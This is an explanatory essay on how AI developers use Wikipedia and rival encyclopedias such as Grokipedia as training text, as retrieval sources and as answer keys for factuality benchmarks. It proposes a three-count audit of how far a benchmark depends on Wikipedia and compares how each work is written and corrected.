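# Reference works as ground truth for AI, and what happens when they split along political lines

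## Reference works and how AI systems use them

A reference work is a curated summary of knowledge that people consult for facts, such as an encyclopedia, a fact database or an official register. Developers of AI language models rely heavily on a few of them. They train models on the text, let models look up pages while answering, and grade the answers against the same pages. The main one is Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since January 2001. It now has rivals whose founders objected to its politics, so an answer that agrees with one encyclopedia can be marked wrong when checked against another.

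Librarians and historians sort sources by their distance from the evidence. A primary source, such as a birth certificate, diary or court record, comes from the event itself or from someone with direct knowledge of it. A secondary source, such as a biography, reports on primary sources and interprets them. An encyclopedia is a tertiary source, which condenses primary and secondary sources without adding analysis. Its articles therefore carry over mistakes from those sources, and its editors can make new ones when summarising. For this reason, universities generally do not accept even good encyclopedias as citations.

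### Verifiability and neutrality

Two rules largely determine what a Wikipedia article contains, and a third bars editors from publishing their own research. The first is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check that every piece of information comes from a reliable published source. An editor who is certain that something is true still may not add it until such a source has published it, and other editors may delete anything that lacks one. An older version of the policy put the threshold for inclusion at "verifiability, not truth". Some editors dislike how outsiders interpreted that phrase, and their Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false* insists that the project does care about truth and has many ways of keeping known falsehoods out. The rule still requires a source because volunteers who do not know one another, and who often write under pseudonyms, can check a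 newspaper article but not each other's private knowledge.

The novelist Emily St John Mandel divorced in November 2022, but Wikipedia continued to describe her as married. When she tried to correct the page, an editor told her that she needed a secondary source. That December she said publicly that all she wanted for Christmas was for a journalist to ask whether she was still married, an appeal Kirkus Reviews reprinted in *Emily St. John Mandel Gives an Unusual Interview*. Slate and the BBC asked her, and the page was changed. She told the BBC, in *Why Emily St John Mandel asked for help getting divorced on Wikipedia*, that Wikipedia did not count her as the expert on her own life. The editor may have been a little strict, since Wikipedia's policy (at least in its 2024 wording) accepts people's own posts as sources about themselves. But the policy makes an exception for claims that involve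 third parties, and a divorce involves a former spouse.

The second rule is the neutral point of view. Articles must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. The views of the public and of the editors themselves don't count. Editors state uncontested facts directly, attribute disputed claims to whoever makes them, and mostly leave out the views of tiny minorities. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, calls this the English edition's first written policy, dating from February 2001. Both rules depend on which sources count as reliable, so whoever decides which newspapers and journals qualify has a great deal of influence over what the articles contain. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of these ratings, and much of the political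 quarrel over the encyclopedia concerns that list.

Wikipedia is also not a single source. It has editions in 348 languages, each with its own editors. Risker reports that many of the younger editions never wrote a neutrality policy or only linked to another edition's, and that a working group proposed a short common policy in June 2026. One editor replied that no neutral point of view exists, and that consensus often comes down to a vote, which ends differently in different editions. That may be too cynical, but a developer who uses Wikipedia as a standard must still choose a language and a date.

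### Ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that evaluators treat as correct, even if some are wrong. The term comes from mapping, where surveyors visited a place to check what an aerial photograph appeared to show. A developer who wants to know how well a program recognises cats collects photographs, pays people to label each one, and counts how often the program's output matches the labels. The labels are the ground truth, although nobody checks them against the animals themselves.

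A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts, with a grading method, that measures how often a model states facts correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on three. A model that gives the true answer every time scores 97. A model trained on the book the key came from can score 100 by repeating the book's errors. A developer who chooses between them by score alone would then choose the less accurate model.

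AI researchers who use Wikipedia as ground truth give it a kind of authority that its own editors decline to give it. Its verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia itself, because anyone can write it, or to cite websites and publications that rely on its text. The ban is meant to prevent circular sourcing, in which another publication repeats a claim from Wikipedia and editors then cite that publication as evidence for the claim. AI researchers are under no such rule, and they have sensible reasons for using Wikipedia, because it is free, enormous and organised by subject.

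### One birth date and three points of entry

The birth date of Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, is a good fact to trace through an AI system because it should be easy to get right. Now I Know's *Wikipedia Can’t Decide on Wikipedia Founder’s Birthday*, a newsletter item from August 2010, quotes his explanation of the confusion. According to his mother, he was born at about 11:30 p.m. on August 7, 1966, but the doctor wrote August 8 on the birth certificate and his parents signed it without noticing. The family discovered the error when Wales went to get a driving permit on his fifteenth birthday and the office sent him home. All his legal documents say August 8. When the newsletter appeared, Wikipedia gave "August 7 or August 8", while Encyclopaedia Britannica gave August 7 with a researcher's note attached. Wikipedia now gives August 8. A contested fact is a factual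 statement that one reference work in use supports and another does not, and Wales's birth date became one for reasons unrelated to politics.

The date can first enter an AI system through the training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing, and according to Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), virtually all large models depend heavily on Wikipedia for that writing. A model trained on enough sentences in which a name precedes a date will produce the date when given the name. What a model can state without looking anything up is called its parametric knowledge. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write whole encyclopedia articles from this knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B wrote the article *Jimmy Wales*, which gives the date as August 7. The date may have come from an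 old copy of Wikipedia, from Britannica, or from any of the pages that repeated them. Readers can't tell which from the article, because a trained model keeps no record of which page supplied which fact.

Retrieval is the second way AI systems use reference works. A system with retrieval turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents, and gives their text to the model, which writes its answer from them and usually adds a link. If the search brings up Wikipedia today, the answer will be August 8. A reader can follow the link to see where the date came from, but this confirms only that the page contains the date, not that the date is correct. Retrieval uses the current page, while training used text from months or years earlier, so the same model can give one date from memory and another with a search tool switched on.

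Third, reference works serve as the answer key for grading what AI systems write. To grade their machine-written articles, Saeed and Razniewski had a second model break each one into at most ten atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. Their system then fetched the Wikipedia article on the same subject and labelled each statement as supported, refuted or, if the article didn't settle the matter, insufficient. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, an average of 68.4% of statements were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski call the first figure the "true rate", but strictly it measures agreement with Wikipedia. A human annotator checked 99 of the verdicts and agreed with between 88% and 94% of those in the supported and insufficient classes, but used the same evidence as the grading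 model. The check therefore shows that the model can read Wikipedia properly, but not whether Wikipedia is right.

Suppose Wales's mother is right, as he seems to think. A model trained on the present text of Wikipedia answers August 8. If a user doubts the answer and turns on retrieval, the system fetches the Wikipedia page, which gives the same date. An evaluator who built the test from Wikipedia then marks the answer correct. Nobody would have reason to be suspicious, because three agreeing results look more convincing than one entry, even though all three rest on the same entry. An evaluator who asked for the birth certificate would find August 8 there too. The Llama article gives August 7, which would be the right date in this case, but a grader working from the current entry would mark it wrong.

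Such grading is still useful. The same Llama article lists Wales's bachelor's degree as from the University of Alabama instead of Auburn University, and a comparison with Wikipedia catches that at once. Models continue to make up many details of this kind, and a large, mostly accurate encyclopedia makes them easy to find. The method is poor at catching errors that the model and the answer key share, and we should expect more of those errors when the two share more training text.

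### Forks

A fork is a reference work that starts from another's text or role and then develops under different editors and rules. The term comes from programming, where a fork is a copy of a program's code that is developed separately.

Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. Anyone who shares a copy must credit the source, indicate any changes, and release altered versions on the same terms. They don't need permission from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, so the Foundation cannot refuse people whose politics it dislikes. The licence does not require altered versions to be accurate or neutral.

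Wikipedia editors who lose an argument may not create a second article on the same subject with a different slant, though they can start a separate encyclopedia. Sanger, now a prominent critic of Wikipedia, wants it to allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, according to DiResta in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

A mirror copies the original and differs from it only by falling out of date. A translation puts the content into another language and tries to preserve its meaning. A political fork begins with a dispute about slant. Its founders want different answers on the disputed subjects, but may be content with the original's answers elsewhere. The other language editions of Wikipedia are not forks in this sense, because although their editors write much of the text from scratch, the project expects every edition to keep to the neutrality principle.

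Three political forks come up repeatedly in discussions of AI. The American lawyer Andrew Schlafly started Conservapedia in 2006 as a conservative alternative to Wikipedia, and its contributors wrote new text for it. Ruwiki is a pro-Russian fork of the Russian-language Wikipedia that operates with the state's approval and also draws on the Great Russian Encyclopedia, the successor to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. The AI model Grok writes and edits Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025 to "purge out the propaganda".

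Grokipedia shows how hard it can be to separate a reference work's text from its role. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of its launch and found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia under the Creative Commons licence. (Triedman discloses part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, though the study was independent of it.) The other articles generally resembled Wikipedia less, but some contained passages that matched it word for word. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal even reproduces a grammatical error from Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996". If both encyclopedias give the same year for that power station, a grader should count them as one source.

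It hardly matters which of the two works supplies the answer key for the Mejia power station, but it matters a great deal for some other subjects. Wikipedia has an article on the "Great Replacement conspiracy theory", while Grokipedia's is called "Great Replacement theory", and Prospect found it vastly more sympathetic to the idea. A model that calls the Great Replacement a conspiracy theory therefore agrees with Wikipedia's title but not Grokipedia's. DiResta, who is firmly on Wikipedia's side, argues that the rival works are meant to gain this kind of influence, since whoever sets the rules about sources also shapes what search engines and chatbots pass on. Wikipedia's critics could agree that the rules have this effect but conclude that the present ones already give one group of editors too much say. Developers who write answer keys can't wait for the two sides to settle the dispute before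 deciding which work, if any, to count as correct. They could keep to Wikipedia, accept an answer that any of the works supports, rely instead on the sources that the works summarise, or drop the question from the test.

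## Checking how far factuality benchmarks rest on Wikipedia

Before deciding what to do about an answer key, a developer should find out how much of it depends on Wikipedia. Links alone are not enough to tell, because the person who wrote a question may have found the answer in a court record and added the Wikipedia link for convenience, or may have looked nowhere else. Benchmark makers sometimes publish a count of the sites they cited, which helps, but someone still has to open the other sources and check where their facts came from.

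### SimpleQA and the two-domain rule

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Newer tests have largely replaced it, but *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how it was built. One annotator wrote each question and linked to a page that supported the answer. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. The annotator also read four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second annotator thought the answer was open to dispute.

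The remaining questions are mostly hard trivia, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what date the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold (October 23, 2018).

The two annotators recorded two to four sources for each question, and OpenAI kept the question only if the sources came from at least two web domains. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 questions, or about 81%. The next most common source was fandom.com, which hosts wikis written by fans and was used for 410 questions.

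The two-domain rule prevents reliance on a single page, but it is a weak test of independence. A question passes if its two sources are Wikipedia and a fan site that copied the date from Wikipedia, because the sites have different domain names. The rule may also have rejected some good evidence. Wei and colleagues' count of sources treats ac.uk, the ending that British universities share, as one domain. If OpenAI applied the rule in the same way, two universities that independently established a fact would have counted as one source.

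As a last check, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the benchmark. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, while the annotator had given an incomplete answer in seven and misread the source in six. The other 28 exposed real faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at around 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as those that asked for a distance without saying whether by road or by air. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In a few cases reputable sources disagreed, as Wikipedia and history.com do on the date of Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

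Two annotators had agreed on the date in the Nixon question and OpenAI had two domains on file for it, but the conflict came to light only when a third person looked. The 3% figure therefore covers only errors that led an annotator to disagree, and misses any that all three took from the same Wikipedia page. Wikipedia was a source for four fifths of the questions, so this could have happened fairly often, but the published figures don't show how often it did. Nixon's date is easy to settle without taking a political side, because the Navy kept a service record.

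### Tests that require Wikipedia

Researchers built tests from Wikipedia well before SimpleQA. For FEVER (2018), annotators rewrote sentences from Wikipedia as claims, some of them false, and labelled each claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using only Wikipedia as evidence. Google's Natural Questions (2019) paired real search queries with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. KILT then moved eleven existing datasets, including both of these, onto a single snapshot of Wikipedia so that researchers could compare systems on the same text. WikiFact, part of Stanford's HELM suite of tests, draws its facts from Wikidata, a database that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts alongside Wikipedia.

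Wikipedia was a sensible choice for much of this work. FEVER tests whether a system can find and read evidence in a given text, so a claim counts as "supported" if Wikipedia supports it, even if the claim is false. By 2024, Wei and colleagues considered Natural Questions too easy for current models.

FACTS Parametric, which Google published in December 2025, keeps the requirement. It has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, and Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that Wikipedia is so common in training data that they can assume nearly every model was trained on the fact, so a wrong answer probably means that the model failed to recall it. If the facts came from obscure documents, a wrong answer might only mean that the developer had never collected them. This is a good reason to use Wikipedia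 for a test of memory, which FACTS Parametric is meant to be, but it doesn't show that the answers are true. Cheng and colleagues also describe the facts as "supported by a primary source", although a librarian would not classify Wikipedia as one.

Google required a supporting Wikipedia page for every question, but told annotators to judge the answers by the web at large and not only by that page. It began with questions that many users had shown an interest in and had its Gemini 2.5 Pro model answer them with a search tool. It kept those for which the search found a supporting Wikipedia page, then removed any that one of five freely downloadable models could answer from memory. Three people checked each remaining question. They marked an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was in dispute. Google discarded these questions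 unless an annotator could fix them with a simple correction, which another annotator then reviewed. It also discarded any question for which the annotators found no supporting Wikipedia page.

That stage will have removed some of Wikipedia's errors, but the rule also excludes from the test every fact that is missing from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia covers only 56.7% of the subjects that came up when their three models wrote encyclopedias from memory, so a model could be badly wrong about many subjects without its score dropping.

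A companion test, FACTS Search, lets models use a search engine, but it also depends heavily on Wikipedia. Google generated 1,200 of its 1,884 questions (64%) from Wikipedia text. Another 356 came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a large fact database, and people wrote the remaining 328. An auditor would need to find out how much of the Knowledge Graph came from Wikipedia before treating those 356 questions as independent of Wikipedia.

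### Other sources, and what developers report now

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program wrote the benchmark's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. It worked from first-party documents, such as a programming language's own manual, and from well-known primary and secondary sources. If it kept strictly to these, it did not use encyclopedias, which are tertiary sources. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, so a model gains nothing by guessing if it is as likely to be wrong as right. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1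 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) also does without Wikipedia, but it depends on another reference work instead. It tests how well models answer the public's questions about government services in the United Kingdom, and its makers generated the expected answers from the text of gov.uk, the government's website. Relying on gov.uk is easy to defend for a question about how to apply for a benefit, because the government sets the rules, but it would be harder to defend for a question about how well the benefit works. The makers worry that gov.uk changes so constantly that the answer key goes out of date almost as soon as they release it, and they are developing a way to issue regular updates.

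At least one large developer now relies on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the public part of that benchmark as its only test of factual accuracy from memory. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, which is presumably 57 on the original scale. The public questions are only a portion of the 6,000, so the comparison with the earlier score of 4.8 is rough, but the improvement in under a year is plainly large. The Decoder, a trade publication, cited the same benchmark when it reported that Claude Opus 5 had gained seven points over Opus 4.8 but still trailed Fable 5.

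SimpleQA is now used mainly as SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 questions that Google cleaned up. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on it for Gemini 3 Pro, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, gives 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The research group Epoch AI still runs the test, but according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it retired its earlier scores on 27 August 2026 and now tells models to guess instead of declining to answer, so older and newer scores aren't directly comparable. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro led the published results of December 2025 with 76.4%, while Claude 4.5 Opus, which declined more often, scored 30.6%. Comparisons between tests should account for their different reliance on Wikipedia, which supports all of the answers in one, probably most in another, and perhaps very few in AA-Omniscience.

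### An audit in three counts

An auditor can use three counts, each as a share of all questions, to measure how far a benchmark depends on any reference work.

1. Count the questions that cite the work.
2. Count the questions that rest on it alone. Open every other source on file for the question and find out where it got the fact. Strike out mirrors, forks, translations and any other page that took the claim from the work. If no source remains, the question rests on the work alone. This includes questions that never cite the work but whose only source copied it.
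3. Count the questions whose answer would change if the work were wrong. Imagine that the work and all its copies gave a different answer, then apply the benchmark's own rule for settling conflicts between sources.

The following sample of 20 questions and its builder are invented. The builder uses the answer that most of the sources give, and discards the question if there is a tie.

| Questions | Sources on file | Cites Wikipedia | Rests on it alone | Answer would change |
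|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wikipedia and one independent source | Yes | No | No (a tie, so the builder discards the question) |
| 5 | Wikipedia and one page that copied it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Wikipedia, one copy and one independent source | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | A fan site that copied Wikipedia | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Independent sources only | No | No | No |
| **20** | | **16 (80%)** | **6 (30%)** | **9 (45%)** |

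The share of questions that cite Wikipedia is about the same as in SimpleQA, but an error in Wikipedia would change the answer to far fewer of them. The share that would change is still larger than the share that rests on Wikipedia alone, because in three questions Wikipedia and a copy of it outnumber an independent source two to one. A builder who counted the copy and the original as one source would get a tie on those questions and discard them, which would lower the share that would change from 45% to 30% with almost no downside.

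The 45% measures how many of the benchmark's answers depend on Wikipedia, not how many are wrong. If Wikipedia were wrong about 2% of such facts (also an invented figure), its mistakes would make about 0.9% of the answer key wrong.

The second count takes the most work. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article, so an auditor can see when an editor added a fact, and a page that published the fact before then can't have copied it from Wikipedia. Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying, like the phrase "Commissioned on 1996" that revealed copying in Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station. A page that cites its own evidence, such as a court file or an interview, is more likely to be independent. For some pages there will be no evidence either way, and the auditor should then report a range instead of guessing.

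*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model for the labelling, although it checked an automatic grader, not an answer key. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims. For claims from biographies, they gave one verdict on the web evidence and another on the Wikipedia evidence. They could answer "cannot tell" and were not allowed to use their own knowledge. An audit also needs enough questions. With a random sample of 20, a result of 45% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, while 400 questions would reduce it to about five.

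An outsider can work out these shares only partly from published information. For SimpleQA the first share is 81%, but the totals by domain don't show which of the second domains were copies. For FACTS Parametric the first share is 100% by rule. The share of answers that would change should be much lower, since annotators searched the wider web and removed conflicts. But the published examples list only a Wikipedia page for each question, so an auditor would have to repeat the search. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, audited for its dependence on gov.uk, would score 100% on all three shares.

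### Where the dependence matters

One objection is that this checking is a lot of work for little return, since most of the facts that Wikipedia supports are uncontroversial and other sources confirm them. Most of the facts in a test like SimpleQA are clearly uncontroversial. No political movement has a position on who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award, and a rival encyclopedia would have no motive to give a different name.

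The evidence for the second half is more mixed. Amatya and colleagues had several versions of a small Llama model write biographies, then checked the claims against both ten web search results and the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. But a web search for a person's name often returns the Wikipedia article itself and pages that draw on it, so this result doesn't show how much of the agreement is independent.

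Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that the web supported. For the models that wrote at length, checking claims against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the accuracy score by about 20 points. It also moved two of the retrained models from below the original model to above it, with a statistically significant lead for one of them. This is probably because Wikipedia's articles left things out, rather than because they were wrong or slanted. A benchmark such as FActScore, which grades machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, can have this problem even when the facts are uncontroversial. SimpleQA mostly avoids it because each question comes with an answer that somebody has already found.

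On political questions, errors in an answer key like SimpleQA's could favour one side. OpenAI used ChatGPT to sort the questions by topic, and it put 709 of them, or 16%, under politics. (In SimpleQA Verified the share is 18%.) Wei and colleagues don't break down the sources by topic, but if Wikipedia is as common a source for politics as for everything else, it is a source for roughly 570 of those questions. Most are probably harmless, because they concern facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as the date a mayor took office.

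The dependence matters for the few questions to which reference works in use give different answers, such as which country Sevastopol is in, how many people died in a particular massacre, or whether a president whom parliament had removed was still the president a week later. OpenAI's rules required indisputable answers, so the annotators should have rejected such questions. But an annotator can only notice a dispute by seeing both sides. One who reads Wikipedia and two newspapers that Wikipedia's editors consider reliable may find that all three agree on a claim that a Russian encyclopedia contradicts. Disputed questions are most likely to get through when all the annotators consult the same side's sources.

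Even so, they would hardly affect the total score. If one in ten of the 570 questions were contested, a model that took the other side on all 57 would lose 1.3 points on the whole benchmark. In OpenAI's original results, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 4.5 points, so those questions alone could not have reversed the order. On the politics questions alone, the same model would lose 8 points. Developers who want to see the effect should therefore report politics separately, and an auditor with time for only 700 questions would learn more from the politics questions than from a random sample of the whole set. Someone should look up each question in at least one reference work with different politics and, where the answers differ, trace both to a primary record if there is one.

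If such an audit found no problems, that would be reassuring about the answer key but not about the models. OpenAI and Google both tried to remove disputed questions from their tests because nobody could grade them fairly. The more of these questions they removed, the less a model's score can show about how it handles contested facts, so a model that always took one side on them could still get full marks.

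## Judging how a rival encyclopedia is written and corrected

When two encyclopedias disagree on a political question, an auditor has to decide how much the disagreement should count. Checking every article in both would take too long, so it is easier to examine how people or programs write and correct each work. This suggests what kinds of error to expect and how long they will last.

1. Who writes the articles?
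2. Who can correct them?
3. How fast does a correction appear?
4. Is the record of changes public, and does it stay the same afterwards?
5. Who can overrule everyone else?

How long an error lasts depends on how soon someone notices it and how soon the encyclopedia accepts a correction. A developer can measure the second delay by finding about 30 small errors, submitting accurate corrections with sources, and timing each one. Planting errors to see who removes them would mislead other readers. A month later, the developer should check that the encyclopedia's log still shows the same decisions.

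The answers help readers decide how much checking a work needs, but they don't settle whether a particular statement is true. Wikipedia's sourcing rule delayed the correction of Emily St John Mandel's marital status for weeks after her divorce. Grokipedia has a much weaker process, but many of its articles are as accurate as Wikipedia's because it copied them.

### Wikipedia's editors and their records

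Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Anyone can change most articles without registering, and the changes appear immediately. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, restrict the articles that people fight over most. For example, editing articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has made 500 edits.

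Every article has an edit history, which lists each past version with its date and the account responsible, and lets a reader compare any two versions line by line. It also has a talk page, where editors argue about what the article should say. Editors archive old arguments instead of deleting them, so a grader who wonders why an article uses a disputed word can usually find the dispute there.

Even a founder of Wikipedia has to argue for changes on the talk page like any other editor. In November 2025 Wales objected to the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that he suggested saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected the description. Editors had already spent a huge amount of time weighing the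 evidence. One told him to show his homework and pointed out that he was "just an editor". The article still had that title in June 2026, when Sanger complained about it.

Wikipedia accepts corrections quickly, but its editors can take years to notice an error. In 2005 somebody added an article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Australian Aboriginal god, and it stayed up for almost ten years. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since the project's first months, admits in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that articles below the top tier don't consistently get much attention. She has recently repaired bias or disinformation in articles on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and wealthy businessmen, among others. A developer should therefore trust a heavily edited article on a famous dispute more than a rarely edited one on a minor politician,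 even though the famous one seems riskier.

Nobody at Wikipedia has the powers of an editor-in-chief. Administrators can lock a page or block an account, and an elected Arbitration Committee rules on editors' conduct, but neither is responsible for deciding what an article says. The Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers and seldom intervenes in content, but in 2024 it took down an article about the Indian news agency ANI's lawsuit against it because the Delhi High Court ordered it to. India's Supreme Court later set that order aside.

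### The ratings of news outlets

Many of these arguments are about sources. Because the same outlets kept coming up, editors began a public table of past decisions, the "perennial sources" list. An editor who doubts an outlet starts a discussion on a noticeboard. Others argue, often for about a month, over stories the outlet got wrong and whether it corrected them. Then an editor who took no part writes up the result, which officially depends on the strength of the arguments, not the number of votes.

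The ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should hardly ever cite a deprecated outlet, and the software can warn them when they try. If editors also blacklist a site, the software blocks links to it. An outlet that isn't on the ratings list has no rating.

Conservative critics object that the list shuts out their side. In 2025 it listed Breitbart, the Daily Caller and the Epoch Times as deprecated and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics, but the left-wing magazines Mother Jones and The Nation as generally reliable. Under the neutrality policy, editors can treat a view that appears mainly in deprecated outlets as fringe and leave it out. Someone who thinks that is unfair can't easily win the argument with more evidence, because much of it would come from the same outlets.

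Editors reply that they rate outlets on their record of errors and corrections. They have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they rate the Wall Street Journal and the libertarian magazine Reason as generally reliable. Gustafson adds that, under the guidance, an outlet can be reliable for some claims but not others, and that she often cites academic journals and books instead of news. The list is also open to inspection and challenge. On a Lawfare podcast, DiResta contrasted it with Grokipedia, which has no such list and in some places cites Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories.

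A lopsided list doesn't show which side is right, because it could result either from prejudiced editors or from right-wing outlets that make more mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing outlets that make mistakes equally often to see whether Wikipedia treats the conservative ones worse. Yang and Colavizza came close to this in their 2024 paper *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, though they studied the outlets that articles cite rather than the list. They found a moderate liberal lean even after accounting for each outlet's factual reliability. This supports the critics, but it depends on third-party reliability ratings, which may also be slanted. David Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, examined the articles' wording and found a mild to moderate tendency to write about right-of-centre public figures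 in more negative language.

Developers who filter training data or citations by Wikipedia's list are adopting these judgments. Another organisation's list would reflect that organisation's own judgments, probably with less of the reasoning made public.

### Sanger's theses and his ban

The most detailed criticism of Wikipedia's process comes from Sanger, who drafted many of its early rules. In September 2025 he posted Nine Theses on his Wikipedia user page.

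1. End decisions by "consensus", which he considers a fiction that hides disagreement.
2. Allow competing articles on one subject, written from different declared viewpoints.
3. Abolish source blacklists.
4. Revive the original neutrality policy, under which articles took no side on contentious issues.
5. Repeal "Ignore all rules". Sanger wrote this rule himself to encourage nervous newcomers, and says that it now protects insiders.
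6. Publish the identities of Wikipedia's most powerful editors.
7. Let the public rate articles.
8. End indefinite blocks, except in rare cases.
9. Set up an elected legislature to make editorial policy.

Most of these proposals are about who has power over articles, and only a few concern what the articles should say. Sanger is surely right that outsiders find it hard to work out who holds that power. Some of his remedies would create new problems. Public ratings can measure how popular an article is with whichever side turns out to vote. Competing articles would show developers where the disputes lie, but a benchmark builder who wanted a single answer would have to choose among several Wikipedia articles as well as among encyclopedias.

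Gustafson answers that the existing rules already allow balanced articles on controversial subjects. When someone disputes a statement, the rule on "due weight" pushes editors to look for more and better sources, and they can go to forums if they still disagree. She says this takes research and patience. That is a reasonable defence of the rules, but not much comfort to someone who has a false statement in their biography and a job that leaves little time to get it corrected. Editors have a more urgent objection to publishing names. In January 2025 The Forward reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and target Wikipedia editors whom it accused of antisemitism.

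On 19 June 2026, Sanger asked for approval of "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". A WikiProject is a group of editors who work together on some part of the encyclopedia. The project's goals included more open decision-making and a wider range of usable sources (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*). Sanger wanted Wikipedia to stop favouring what he calls the GASP (globalist, academic, secular and progressive) point of view, and to be fairer to groups he thinks it disfavours, including conservatives, Zionists and some Hindus and Christians.

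He posted a link to the discussion on social media. He had also told an Indian podcast that people who want to challenge anti-Hindu bias should join the site and his project and "learn how to play the game". Other editors reported him for canvassing, Wikipedia's term for notifying people in order to tilt a discussion. On Monday 22 June a member of the Arbitration Committee closed the case and banned him indefinitely. In the closing statement, the member wrote that editors generally agreed he had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopaedia", and that many were concerned he had called for "outing", the publication of editors' personal details.

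Sanger denies all the accusations. He says he told his followers about the discussion without asking them to take his side or even to take part. He also says he wants certain high-ranking editors to disclose their own names, not others to expose them. *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I'm Banned for Life* (Sanger, 2026) presents the ban as punishment for independent thinking. Gustafson insists that the offence was recruiting supporters elsewhere, not starting the project. In her view, such recruiting fills a discussion with one side's friends and prevents other editors from checking who invited them.

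The canvassing charge has some merit, because people who follow Sanger online mostly share his opinion of Wikipedia, and sending them a link was likely to tilt the discussion whatever he asked them to do. His complaint about the procedure also has some merit, because there were no formal charges, his accusers could help decide the outcome, and the ban came only three days after his application. "Banned for life" is an overstatement, because an indefinite ban has no end date but can be appealed. The episode also answers the fifth question fairly well, by showing that a large enough group of established editors can remove anyone, including a co-founder, and that the public can read how they did it.

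### Grokipedia and its suggestion queue

Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), writes Grokipedia. Musk said before the launch that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). The site opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, by PolitiFact's count, and had more than six million by August 2026.

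Readers who log in can highlight a passage and propose a change through a form, but they can't edit the article themselves. Grok reviews the proposal, which moves from "in review" to "approved" or "rejected" and, if approved, to "implemented". Each article has a public log of these suggestions. In the first few months the median suggestion got a decision in roughly three minutes, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. That speed will appeal to anyone who has spent a month arguing with Wikipedia's editors. But nobody can edit the page while Grok decides, and readers whose proposals are rejected can't appeal to a human editor.

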